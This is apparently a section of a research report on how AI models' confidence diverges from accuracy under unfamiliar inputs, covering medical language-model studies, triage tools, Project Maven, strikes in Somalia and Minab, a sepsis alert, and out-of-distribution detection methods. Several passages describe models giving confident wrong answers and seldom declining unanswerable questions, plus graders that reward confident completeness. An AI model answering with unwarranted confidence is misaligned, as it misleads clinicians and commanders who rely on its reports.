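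Newer models' confidence matches their accuracy more closely on ordinary exam questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 questions from 20 medical specialties. The average gap between confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error) was 0.127 for GPT-4o, but 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.094 for Gemini 2.5, all from 2025. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but overconfident. The error also varied by subject, averaging 0.041 across the models for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

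GPT-5.5's error on MetaMedQA was 0.062, even though that test includes missing answers and unanswerable questions. Overconfidence on written medical questions has therefore fallen a good deal since 2024, at least in OpenAI's models. But GPT-5, which had been well calibrated, became overconfident when the right answer was removed. Its share of correct responses fell from 83 to 19 percent, while its average confidence fell only from 81 to 69 percent. Lehmann and colleagues' image networks behaved similarly when artificial cloud covered their pictures.

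Small models also lower their confidence somewhat when evidence is weak. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 fictional cases in which GPT-4.1-nano had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and the effects of depression. Its confidence averaged 85 percent when the evidence was strong and clear, and 64 percent when the evidence was evenly balanced and partly missing. It did worst on cases that moderately favored Alzheimer-type decline but contained conflicting signs, where it was right in 4 of 9 trials with an average confidence of 73 percent. Those nine trials were three cases in three wordings, so this is only weak evidence of where the model fails. In a further comparison, newer GPT models were not necessarily better at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. This contrasts with GPT-5.5's improvement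 on MetaMedQA, possibly because the result depends heavily on the kind of question.

### How much medicine is new to a large model

A supporter of these systems could object that such tests are contrived, and that few real injuries are wholly new to a model trained on an enormous amount of medical text. A new weapon still burns, cuts, crushes or poisons, and a model can combine what it has learned about each. Exam results show how broad that knowledge is. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested the 2025 models on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination and reports scores of 97.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96.3 percent for GPT-5, 96.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 95.6 percent for Grok-4. *Comparative evaluation and performance of large language models* reports that even GPT-4o scored 89.0 percent on a 77-question practice test in critical care,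 compared with 61.9 percent for human physicians, although every model in that study also gave some wrong answers consistently.

A language model can also use new information without retraining. For example, someone can paste military surgeons' description of the injuries from a new weapon into the question. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 openly available models on 200 written radiology questions. Adding a clinician's short explanation raised average accuracy from 73.5 to 94.1 percent. The share of answers that were wrong, clinically risky and stable when the researchers repeated the question fell from 8.0 to 1.6 percent.

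This is the most that good information could achieve, because the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations. Software that searched a radiology reference site helped much less. A single search raised accuracy to 76.0 percent and cut the confident, risky errors to 5.7 percent. A multi-step search reached 78.1 percent accuracy but left those errors at 8.0 percent.

Stability was also a poor sign that an answer was safe. Without any added information, it averaged 94.9 percent for right answers and 87.8 percent for high-risk wrong ones. Asking several models may not catch the errors either, because they clustered on the same questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error.

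Exam cases also differ from a medic's work in that the examiner has already chosen which facts to present. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* reports that a US team studied 21 models in 2026 and concluded that the models' reasoning was still limited at the stage of initial diagnosis. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues wrote in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (November 2026) that models do well on specialty exams but worse in complex medical reasoning.

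The supporter's argument is therefore strong for rare but well-documented injuries. It is weaker for the first casualties of a new weapon, whose injuries no one has written about yet, and for injuries whose right treatment depends on the circumstances.

### Triage and combat casualty care

*Triage* means deciding which patients need care most urgently. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) points out that this decision combines a probability with a value judgment. Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care, and suppose that missing an emergency is r times as bad as sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. Sending the patient is better when r × p is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is greater than 1/(1 + r). If r is 9, anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of needing emergency care should go.

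A model that keeps a patient with a p of 20 percent at home may have underestimated the risk, or estimated it correctly but given too little weight to a missed emergency. A confident "no need for hospital" doesn't show which error the model made. The study therefore collects the probability and the decision in separate conversations, and repeats the decision question with seven stated values of r. An armed force could use the same method to find out whether a triage model needs better medical information or different instructions.

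Through its In the Moment program, the US defense research agency DARPA has studied algorithms that make triage decisions in scripted emergencies. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes the program's aim as helping human decision-makers in medical triage emergencies. In a related approach, the software in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) gives a language model a medical triage scenario with numbered choices, and the model returns the number of its choice along with its reasoning. The researchers then try to steer those choices toward particular attributes of a human decision-maker.

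This work is about whose priorities a model should follow, which matters when several choices are medically defensible. It does not test whether the model recognizes an unfamiliar injury. Like a closed-set classifier, a model choosing from a numbered list must pick an option even when none fits, unless one of the choices is to decline. The models in the 2024 paper (Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2) date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones.

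Probasco and colleagues have a different worry, that people in the armed forces are likely to use general-purpose language models for tasks that nobody has checked. A narrow tool has an obvious purpose, but users of a model that converses on any subject can't easily tell which tasks it was tested on.

*TC3-VLM* (Kim, Chng and colleagues, 2026) warns that civilian and battlefield protocols differ in several situations where mistakes have serious consequences. A model trained mainly on civilian medicine could recognize a wound correctly and still recommend a treatment that conflicts with military doctrine. This resembles concept shift. Because the wound is familiar, a detector of unfamiliar wounds would be unlikely to flag it.

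Researchers produced 7,585 questions and answers from 374 public training and field videos to adapt models to battlefield care. They used most of these to retrain three open models that handle both images and text, and kept 1,201 from separate videos for testing. The best retrained model, with 8 billion parameters, outscored a general model with 72 billion. The retrained model averaged 4.58 out of 5 for medical accuracy, adherence to protocol, completeness, usefulness for action and safety. The researchers present it as a training and reference aid.

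Other language models, from the same families as those that wrote the questions and answers, produced these scores. The two judges came within one point of each other on more than 75 percent of responses, which is loose agreement on a five-point scale. The largest gains were in completeness and usefulness for action. A grader that rewards those qualities could easily mark down a model for replying that it can't tell from the picture, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. One of the three retrained models, Qwen2-VL-7B, already seldom declined unanswerable questions in the same team's earlier test on combat-care images.

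## Field tests, strike investigations and medical systems in use

The best-known public account of a military AI system that includes its confidence is of a US Air Force test from 2021.

### The Air Force missile test

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), an article on the news site Defense One, reported a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in December 2021. The program first received images of one surface-to-surface missile, taken by a sensor from the side and above. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

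That last phrase could mean that the program's average confidence was 90 percent, 65 points above its accuracy. It could also mean that the program was confident in 90 of every 100 answers, by some standard that Simpson did not give.

The program made many confident errors on either reading. On the first, which the headline follows, confidence averaged 90 percent, so at least half of the answers must have had a confidence of 80 percent or more. Only 25 in 100 answers were right, so at least 25 in 100 were wrong with a confidence of 80 percent or more. On the second reading, the program was confident in 90 of every 100 answers. At most 25 of those 90 were right, so at least 65 were wrong.

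The Air Force published no data from the test, so it isn't clear what "25 percent" means. It could mean that a quarter of the objects the program marked were missiles, or that the program found a quarter of the missiles present. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Shaya's radar tests showed that a new angle can cause a loss of this size by itself, but nobody outside the project can tell whether that happened here. Simpson's explanation was that "we fed it the wrong training data".

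Some details changed as the story spread. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes the target as a surface-to-air missile, but Defense One mentions these missiles in a general remark about how hard it is to get pictures of Chinese and Russian ones, which may have caused the confusion. A 2026 article in Military Times gives the 25 percent as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", though Defense One describes only a test of an experimental program. These retellings don't corroborate one another. Military Times credits Defense One, as did Air Force Magazine in a news digest that December.

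The account is still credible, because Simpson was describing a failure in the Air Force's own program and said that such results were no reason to stop pursuing the technology. It is good evidence that a military recognizer has been confidently wrong after its inputs changed. But it is a single example that Simpson chose to illustrate a problem, so it can't show how common the problem is.

The conditions that produced this failure are probably common, however. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in Defense One, attributes such failures to training data with too many images of one kind and too few from other angles, distances or conditions. Developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but an armed force may have a great deal of overhead imagery and very little of any other kind.

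### Project Maven's accuracy

Project Maven, the Pentagon's main program for applying AI to surveillance imagery, has two parts that news reports often treat as one. The first is a set of computer-vision models that detect objects in video and images. The second is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines drone, radar, satellite and text data on one screen and helps staff process targets. Accuracy figures for the detection models are little guide to how well the Maven Smart System performs.

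Maven's vision models reached US forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that Shabibi (2026) cites in *Maven's dawn*. According to accounts of the early period, more than half of the detections were wrong. Manson's 2024 Bloomberg feature *AI Warfare Is Already Here* reports that a later version identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow, Maven's accuracy reportedly fell below 30 percent.

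The snow figure is the closest public match to SEI's desert-to-snow scenario. Shabibi reports that developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, which would have contained no snow. But they had several years to add other imagery before Manson's article appeared, and nobody has published what the later training data contained.

It is also unclear how much of the fall was due to the model. Snow hides parts of a vehicle and lowers contrast, so people would probably do worse too, but there is no matching human figure for snow. If analysts also fell from 84 to 50 percent in snow, poor images would explain much of Maven's loss. If they stayed near 84, the model's training would be the likelier cause. The figures also don't include the model's confidence. A model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 30 percent confidence is inaccurate but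 well calibrated, so an operator could ignore it in winter.

The early and later figures may measure different things. The share of detections that are wrong depends on how many rocks and sheds the model marks as vehicles, whereas the share of objects identified correctly depends on how well it names the objects it is meant to find. A developer can lower the share of wrong detections by raising the confidence threshold, but this also removes some correct ones.

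No newer accuracy figure for the Maven Smart System appears to be public, although its use has grown greatly. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war against Iran in February 2026, with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, praised AI tools for helping leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The number of targets and the speed of decisions don't measure how often the software was right.

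### A correct detection at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were driving their friend Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press. A US helicopter attack killed both Qurmos, and Barakat lost an arm.

Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, through Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that most surveillance was aimed at the compound, and that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

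On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and a person appears to have made the mistake of treating the people in it as a threat. The case is sometimes described as an AI error, but a test of vehicle detection would have scored Maven's output as a success. Barisha therefore isn't evidence of misrecognition after a distribution shift.

Maven may still have contributed to the deaths, because without its detection the commander might never have known about the vehicle. A tool that finds more vehicles gives its users more chances to misjudge one, even if every detection is correct. A vehicle that appears on a screen during a raid may also look suspicious because the system picked it out. Evidence that Maven had labeled the vehicle as hostile would suggest that Maven itself had made an error, but the public account includes no such label and no confidence score.

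### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) repeats the counts from Shabibi's article. The death counts are minimums.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
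| Civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the rise in strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 or so reflect deadlier strikes.

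Even those 19 have another possible cause. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This relaxed a rule that had required commanders there to be nearly certain a strike would not harm civilians. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more harm per strike, with or without AI. The numbers are also small enough that the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31.

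A comparison with a region that had the same rule change but no Maven could help separate the effects of the two. So could a list of the strikes that used AI, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones did. Shabibi concludes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The article's main claim is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, which its advocates have said it would do. That claim is more modest and better supported.

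Unfamiliar terrain is also an unlikely cause of errors in Somalia, since Maven's first training footage came from there. The Somali deaths could involve other differences from the training footage, such as a new kind of vehicle or a different camera, but there is no public evidence of this.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, gives a death toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. There is still no complete public list of the dead.

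It is clearer who was responsible for the strike than what caused it. In September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, AsiaOne reported in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Trump had said in June, "I don't think it was us", according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by the radio station 95.5 WSB.

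The Pentagon began its own investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not released them by late November.

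The details made public point to old information. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, found that the building was once inside the base's perimeter and was walled off at some point between 2013 and 2016. Sgourdou (2026), relaying a CNN report for HuffPost Greece, writes that US personnel ignored warnings about old entries in the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* draws on a Los Angeles Times report that blames the military's aging databases and a missed note identifying the site as a school.

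If these reports are right, a record seems to have described the site correctly at one time and then gone out of date. This differs from the recognition error in SEI's scenarios, which here would have meant a model labeling a current image of the school as a military building. Better image recognition could have corrected the record only if someone had used it to check the site again.

The two failures need different remedies. A recognizer needs training pictures from the new conditions or a way to flag unfamiliar inputs, while a database needs dated entries and regular checks. If, for illustration, 2 percent of listed sites changed their use each year, about 18 percent of the entries would be wrong after ten years without review, and nothing in them would show which ones. The Decoder describes one possible safeguard, which is to compare entries automatically with public services such as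 Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person.

AI may have made the old record more dangerous by speeding up the work around it. O'Connor notes that media reports, citing US officials, blame "an over-reliance on AI" as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said that unchallenged false assumptions often caused such harm, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

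No public report describes a recognition error in this case, so it should not count as an example of one. Such an error remains possible until the Pentagon releases its findings. For instance, a vision model could have examined a recent image and wrongly confirmed the old entry.

### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

Hospital records are much better than battlefield records, and one hospital alert system is a well-documented case of changing inputs. The software, sold by Epic Systems, uses a hospital's electronic records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It alerts staff when the risk score is high.

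In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. COVID-19 had changed the patient population and, with it, the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever had often pointed to a bacterial infection, but now it often came from the new virus, for which the software had no separate output.

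The effect also appeared outside Michigan. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that total daily alerts rose by 43 percent around the start of the pandemic while patient numbers fell by 35 percent, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

Some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and even a perfect system would have raised more alerts per patient. Severe COVID-19 can also cause organ damage that meets the definition of sepsis. The study counted alerts without determining how many were correct, so it shows that the system's behavior changed but not how large its error was.

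The pandemic also can't take all the blame, because the alert had performed poorly before it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital in 2018 and 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in the developer's information. For every 1,000 stays, the results work out roughly as follows:

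| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

The alert missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight alerts was for a patient who had it. Some of the gap between 0.63 and the developer's figures may come from differences between Michigan's patients and those in the training data, or from different definitions of sepsis, since a model's score can vary widely with the definition used.

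These errors were not confident in the sense of the Air Force test, because the researchers counted an alert whenever the score reached 6 on a scale that runs to 100. An alert was closer to a prompt to check the patient than to a firm diagnosis. The failure was also easy to notice, because nurses and doctors received far more alerts than before. If the pandemic had instead made the system miss more patients, staff would have seen fewer alerts and might have taken much longer to react.

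### Aids for battlefield medics

The US Army developed APPRAISE-HRI, a tool that estimates whether an injured person is bleeding dangerously. It uses heart rate and blood pressure to place a casualty in one of three risk levels. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in 2024. Stallings, Laxminarayan and colleagues describe the method in a 2023 paper, *APPRAISE-HRI*, which used data from trauma patients in civilian care.

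Soldiers' readings could differ from those patients' readings for several reasons. Young, fit people can lose a lot of blood before their blood pressure drops, so a soldier may look safer than an older civilian with the same injury. Running, pain and fear raise the heart rate without any bleeding, which could make a lightly injured soldier look worse. A medic may also have applied a tourniquet before taking the first reading. In each case the measurements fall within the normal range, so a check for impossible values would not flag them.

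These are reasons to test the tool on combat casualties, but they don't show that it fails on them. One advantage is that it doesn't need to recognize the wound. Bleeding caused by a new weapon should still affect blood pressure, whereas a classifier of wound photographs might have no suitable label. But the tool assesses only the risk of bleeding, and a low risk doesn't rule out a blocked airway or a brain injury. No published study appears to compare its risk levels with outcomes in combat.

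The DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition that held its first event in 2024, tests more ambitious systems. Teams send drones and ground robots into simulated disasters to find casualties and assess them from a distance. The systems have to report details such as severe bleeding, difficulty breathing and vital signs. In a separate part of the competition, teams use patient data to predict who will need life-saving treatment.

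The simulated disasters test changing surroundings better than clinic photographs do, because organizers can add darkness, dust and obstacles. They are less useful for testing unfamiliar injuries, because mannequins and actors in makeup replace most of what a medic would see, and the organizers have to decide in advance what each injury looks like. A robot could learn to recognize theatrical blood and do worse on real wounds, or it could do better on real casualties, whose breathing and pulse change in ways that an actor can't imitate. Only tests on real patients could show which is more likely.

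### Why the cause is so hard to prove

To attribute a death to a confident error on an unfamiliar input, an investigator would have to establish that:

1. the input differed from the training data in a way that mattered to the model;
2. the model's answer was wrong;
3. the model gave that answer high confidence;
4. the person in charge relied on it and would otherwise have acted differently.

The Air Force test comes closest on the first three points, but it harmed nobody and involved no decision to strike. In the strike cases, secrecy blocks the inquiry from the start. According to Shabibi, the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven remains classified, so the public can't even compare them with strikes that didn't use it.

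The number of civilians killed is also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there have killed 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, although it has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026.

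Investigators often lack the model's confidence score too. Software may show a box around a vehicle and discard the probability behind it. An investigator with the original image and the exact version of the model could run it again and recover the score, but not if developers have replaced the model or the image survives only in compressed form. Investigators also need the training data to determine whether the scene was unfamiliar.

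Even a complete log from the model would not explain the human's part in a decision to strike. A commander may have acted on an intercepted call or an informant's report and barely looked at the software. Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they always leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. The operator can catch a recognition error, but can also make a new mistake after a correct detection.

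Public cases are a biased sample. When an analyst rejects a false detection, no strike follows and no journalist investigates. Users may also never learn that a model missed an enemy vehicle in snow. Investigations mostly begin after civilians are killed, so even more of them wouldn't show how often a recognizer is wrong.

Armed forces could collect much of the missing evidence themselves. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that militaries which don't assess the effects of their AI tools can't tell whether the tools help. The Michigan researchers could show that an alert performed poorly because the hospital had stored both its scores and the patients' later diagnoses. A targeting unit would likewise need to record the system's score and what the object turned out to be for every detection, including those its analysts rejected.

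## Tests of methods that detect unfamiliar inputs or decline to answer

To stop a mistake before anyone acts on it, software has to identify doubtful inputs as they arrive. A language model can decline to answer in words, but the models in the tests above often failed to do so. An image classifier usually needs a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unfamiliar each image seems and flags it for a person if the score crosses a threshold.

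### The cost of a threshold

Suppose a surveillance system processes 1,000 images, 20 of which show something unfamiliar. Its detector flags 80 percent of the unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 10 percent of the familiar ones. An analyst therefore receives 114 flagged images, 16 unfamiliar and 98 familiar, while the other four unfamiliar images go through unchecked.

Most of the flags are false because familiar images are so much more common. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6 percent without any loss in detection. If 200 of the 1,000 images were unfamiliar, perhaps after a move to a new region, the same detector would flag 160 of them and 80 of the 800 familiar ones, so two thirds of its flags would be right. AUROC does not reflect how common unfamiliar images are, because it compares one unfamiliar image with one familiar image at a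 time, so a detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

### What the scores measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure something other than whether an input is new.

The simplest is the classifier's highest probability,

s(x) = max_k p(k|x)

where k runs over the classes. The detector flags the input when s(x) is low. This needs no extra training, but it is no help with the extremely distant inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

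The *energy score* keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. It is the logarithm of the sum of e^score over all classes. For raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, it is 4.07. If every raw score is 10 lower, it falls to −5.93, but the highest softmax probability is 0.94 in both cases. The energy score can therefore flag an image that matches every class poorly.

Other detectors use the network's internal features, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the class scores. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, here in its squared form:

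D(x) = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

Here z is the list of features for the input, μ_k is the average list for class k in the training data, and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. A difference of 5 from the class average adds 25 to D(x) in the first feature but only 1 in the second, where such differences are common. A simpler alternative is the distance to the nearest training example, or to the tenth or hundredth nearest.

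Developers can also train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Let H be entropy, which is higher when probabilities are more evenly spread. Then

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

If two networks both give "military" a probability of 0.5, their predictions are equally uncertain and their disagreement is zero. If one gives it 1 and the other 0, the average is still 0.5, but all of the uncertainty comes from their disagreement.

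*Outlier exposure* changes the training itself. Developers collect example outliers and minimize

L = (average loss on training examples) + α × (average loss on outliers)

The loss on an outlier is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, and α sets how much the outliers count.

Finally, some methods model the inputs without using their labels. They estimate p(x), how common inputs like x are in the training data, and flag inputs with low p(x).

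### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of candidate labels, with a guarantee of how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose a developer wants the sets to be right at least 90 percent of the time and has 99 labeled images that the classifier did not train on. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each of the 99 images, subtract the probability of the correct label from 1. The result is small when the classifier did well.
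2. Sort the results and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff, q. (With n images and an allowed error rate of a, the position is (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.)
3. For a new image, return every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of falling within the cutoff. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor classifier will produce larger sets.

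A shift in the inputs breaks the symmetry. Suppose the desert images used for the invented classifier that relied on contrast with the ground give a cutoff that admits labels with a probability of at least 0.88. In the snow, the classifier gives the dark civilian car a probability of 0.88 for "military", so the car's set contains only the wrong label. It gives the white military truck 0.73 for "civilian" and 0.27 for "military", so the truck's set is empty. An empty set is a useful warning, but here it appears for only one of the two mistakes.

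If a vehicle's type is missing from the classifier's list, no set can contain the right label. For some covariate shifts, developers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. They can't do this without such images, and the desert collection contained no dark cars on snow. Even without a shift, the 90 percent guarantee is an average over all inputs, so a system could meet it and still fail on one rare type of vehicle every time.

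### Uncertain, unusual and new

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. One that has learned to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck because the dog shares some feature that distinguishes trucks from cars.

Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95 percent accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because its training only required it to tell cats from airplanes and trucks.

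This test used one detector on a small network with three classes, and a network trained on many kinds of animal would probably do better. But the problem also appeared in networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that no real detector would have. Even with features from the largest model, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups, and its AUROC stayed below 0.95.

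Irrelevant features caused further errors. Measuring distance along only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the best combinations for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer would need to know in advance what kind of images the system would encounter.

Uncertainty is also a poor sign of novelty because a classifier can be unsure which of two familiar objects in a photograph to name. Uncertainty scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted an average of more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

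Disagreement among several networks is an unreliable sign of an unfamiliar input. The networks increasingly agree as the amount of training data grows, and with unlimited data they would agree completely, though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Disagreement can even be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a trained network's weights and averaged the predictions of the noisy copies. This average stayed closer to the original prediction on unknown inputs than on known ones, so their detector treats a small change as a sign of novelty.

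Training a network on example outliers helps mainly when they resemble the unfamiliar inputs it later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognized bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice. The rare skin conditions that Guha Roy and colleagues used as outliers probably worked better because they were more like the unseen conditions.

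In Li and colleagues' test, outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, a condition called covariate shift. A developer who used outlier exposure to detect new vehicles could therefore make the system worse at recognizing a known truck in snow.

Modeling the data alone, as p(x), avoids dependence on the classifier's features, but the chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x|unfamiliar)/p(x), and the training data contain no information about the numerator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centered on 0 for familiar inputs and the other on 2 for unfamiliar ones. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, although an input of 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. This model's AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centered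 far to the left would rate larger numbers as more unusual and score 0.92, the highest AUROC possible in this example.

### Errors that an imperfect detector still catches

Li and colleagues show that these scores cannot reliably identify every unfamiliar input, but a detector that misses some can still be useful. In the example of 1,000 images, four of the 20 unfamiliar ones went unchecked with the detector, whereas all 20 would have gone unchecked without it.

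Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, argue that a system should aim to reject its likely errors, whatever their cause. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. They judge a system by its *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers, and its *selection risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. By this standard, an uncertainty score is acceptable if it tends to be higher for wrong answers. Such a score would still miss the dark car on snow, because the classifier is confident in its wrong answer.

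A roadside vehicle classifier is a fairly favorable case. Padmanaban and Feng (2026), in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification*, trained it to sort vehicles into six types, such as minivan and pickup truck. It answers "unknown" when the highest probability it gives any type is below 0.60. They tested it on vehicles passing a street camera in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and then, with the same threshold and no retraining, on 311 images taken from a research bicycle in other places. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

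| | Correct | "Unknown" | Wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, Ann Arbor (3,805) | 93.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| All vehicles, new source (311) | 88.7% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Minivans, Ann Arbor (126) | 91.3% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Minivans, new source (16) | 56.3% | 25.0% | 18.8% |

Minivans had the largest drop. Padmanaban and Feng attribute it almost entirely to the rise in abstention from 2.4 to 25.0 percent. Abstention does account for almost two thirds of the decline, but the share of wrong labels also tripled. The new set has only 16 minivans, so one vehicle changes each figure by about 6 points.

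The classifier answered "unknown" for about half of all the vehicles it failed to identify. When it named a type, it was right 94 percent of the time on the new images and 97 percent of the time in Ann Arbor. The Ann Arbor results may be somewhat inflated, because some of the training pictures came from the same footage. The shift to the new images was also mild, and every vehicle belonged to one of the six types.

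New types are harder to detect. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained a classifier on 50 types of aircraft and tested it on 50 others. They counted only the unknown aircraft that the classifier labeled with at least 90 percent confidence. A threshold on the highest probability accepted 87 percent of these as known types, and a threshold on the energy score accepted 98 percent. The measure is deliberately harsh because it excludes the unknown aircraft that the classifier was unsure about.

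Replacing an older pretrained network with a stronger one raised the share of known aircraft that the system correctly identified and accepted from 10 to 50 percent, but it also raised the share of high-confidence unknown aircraft that the system accepted from 48 to 87 percent.

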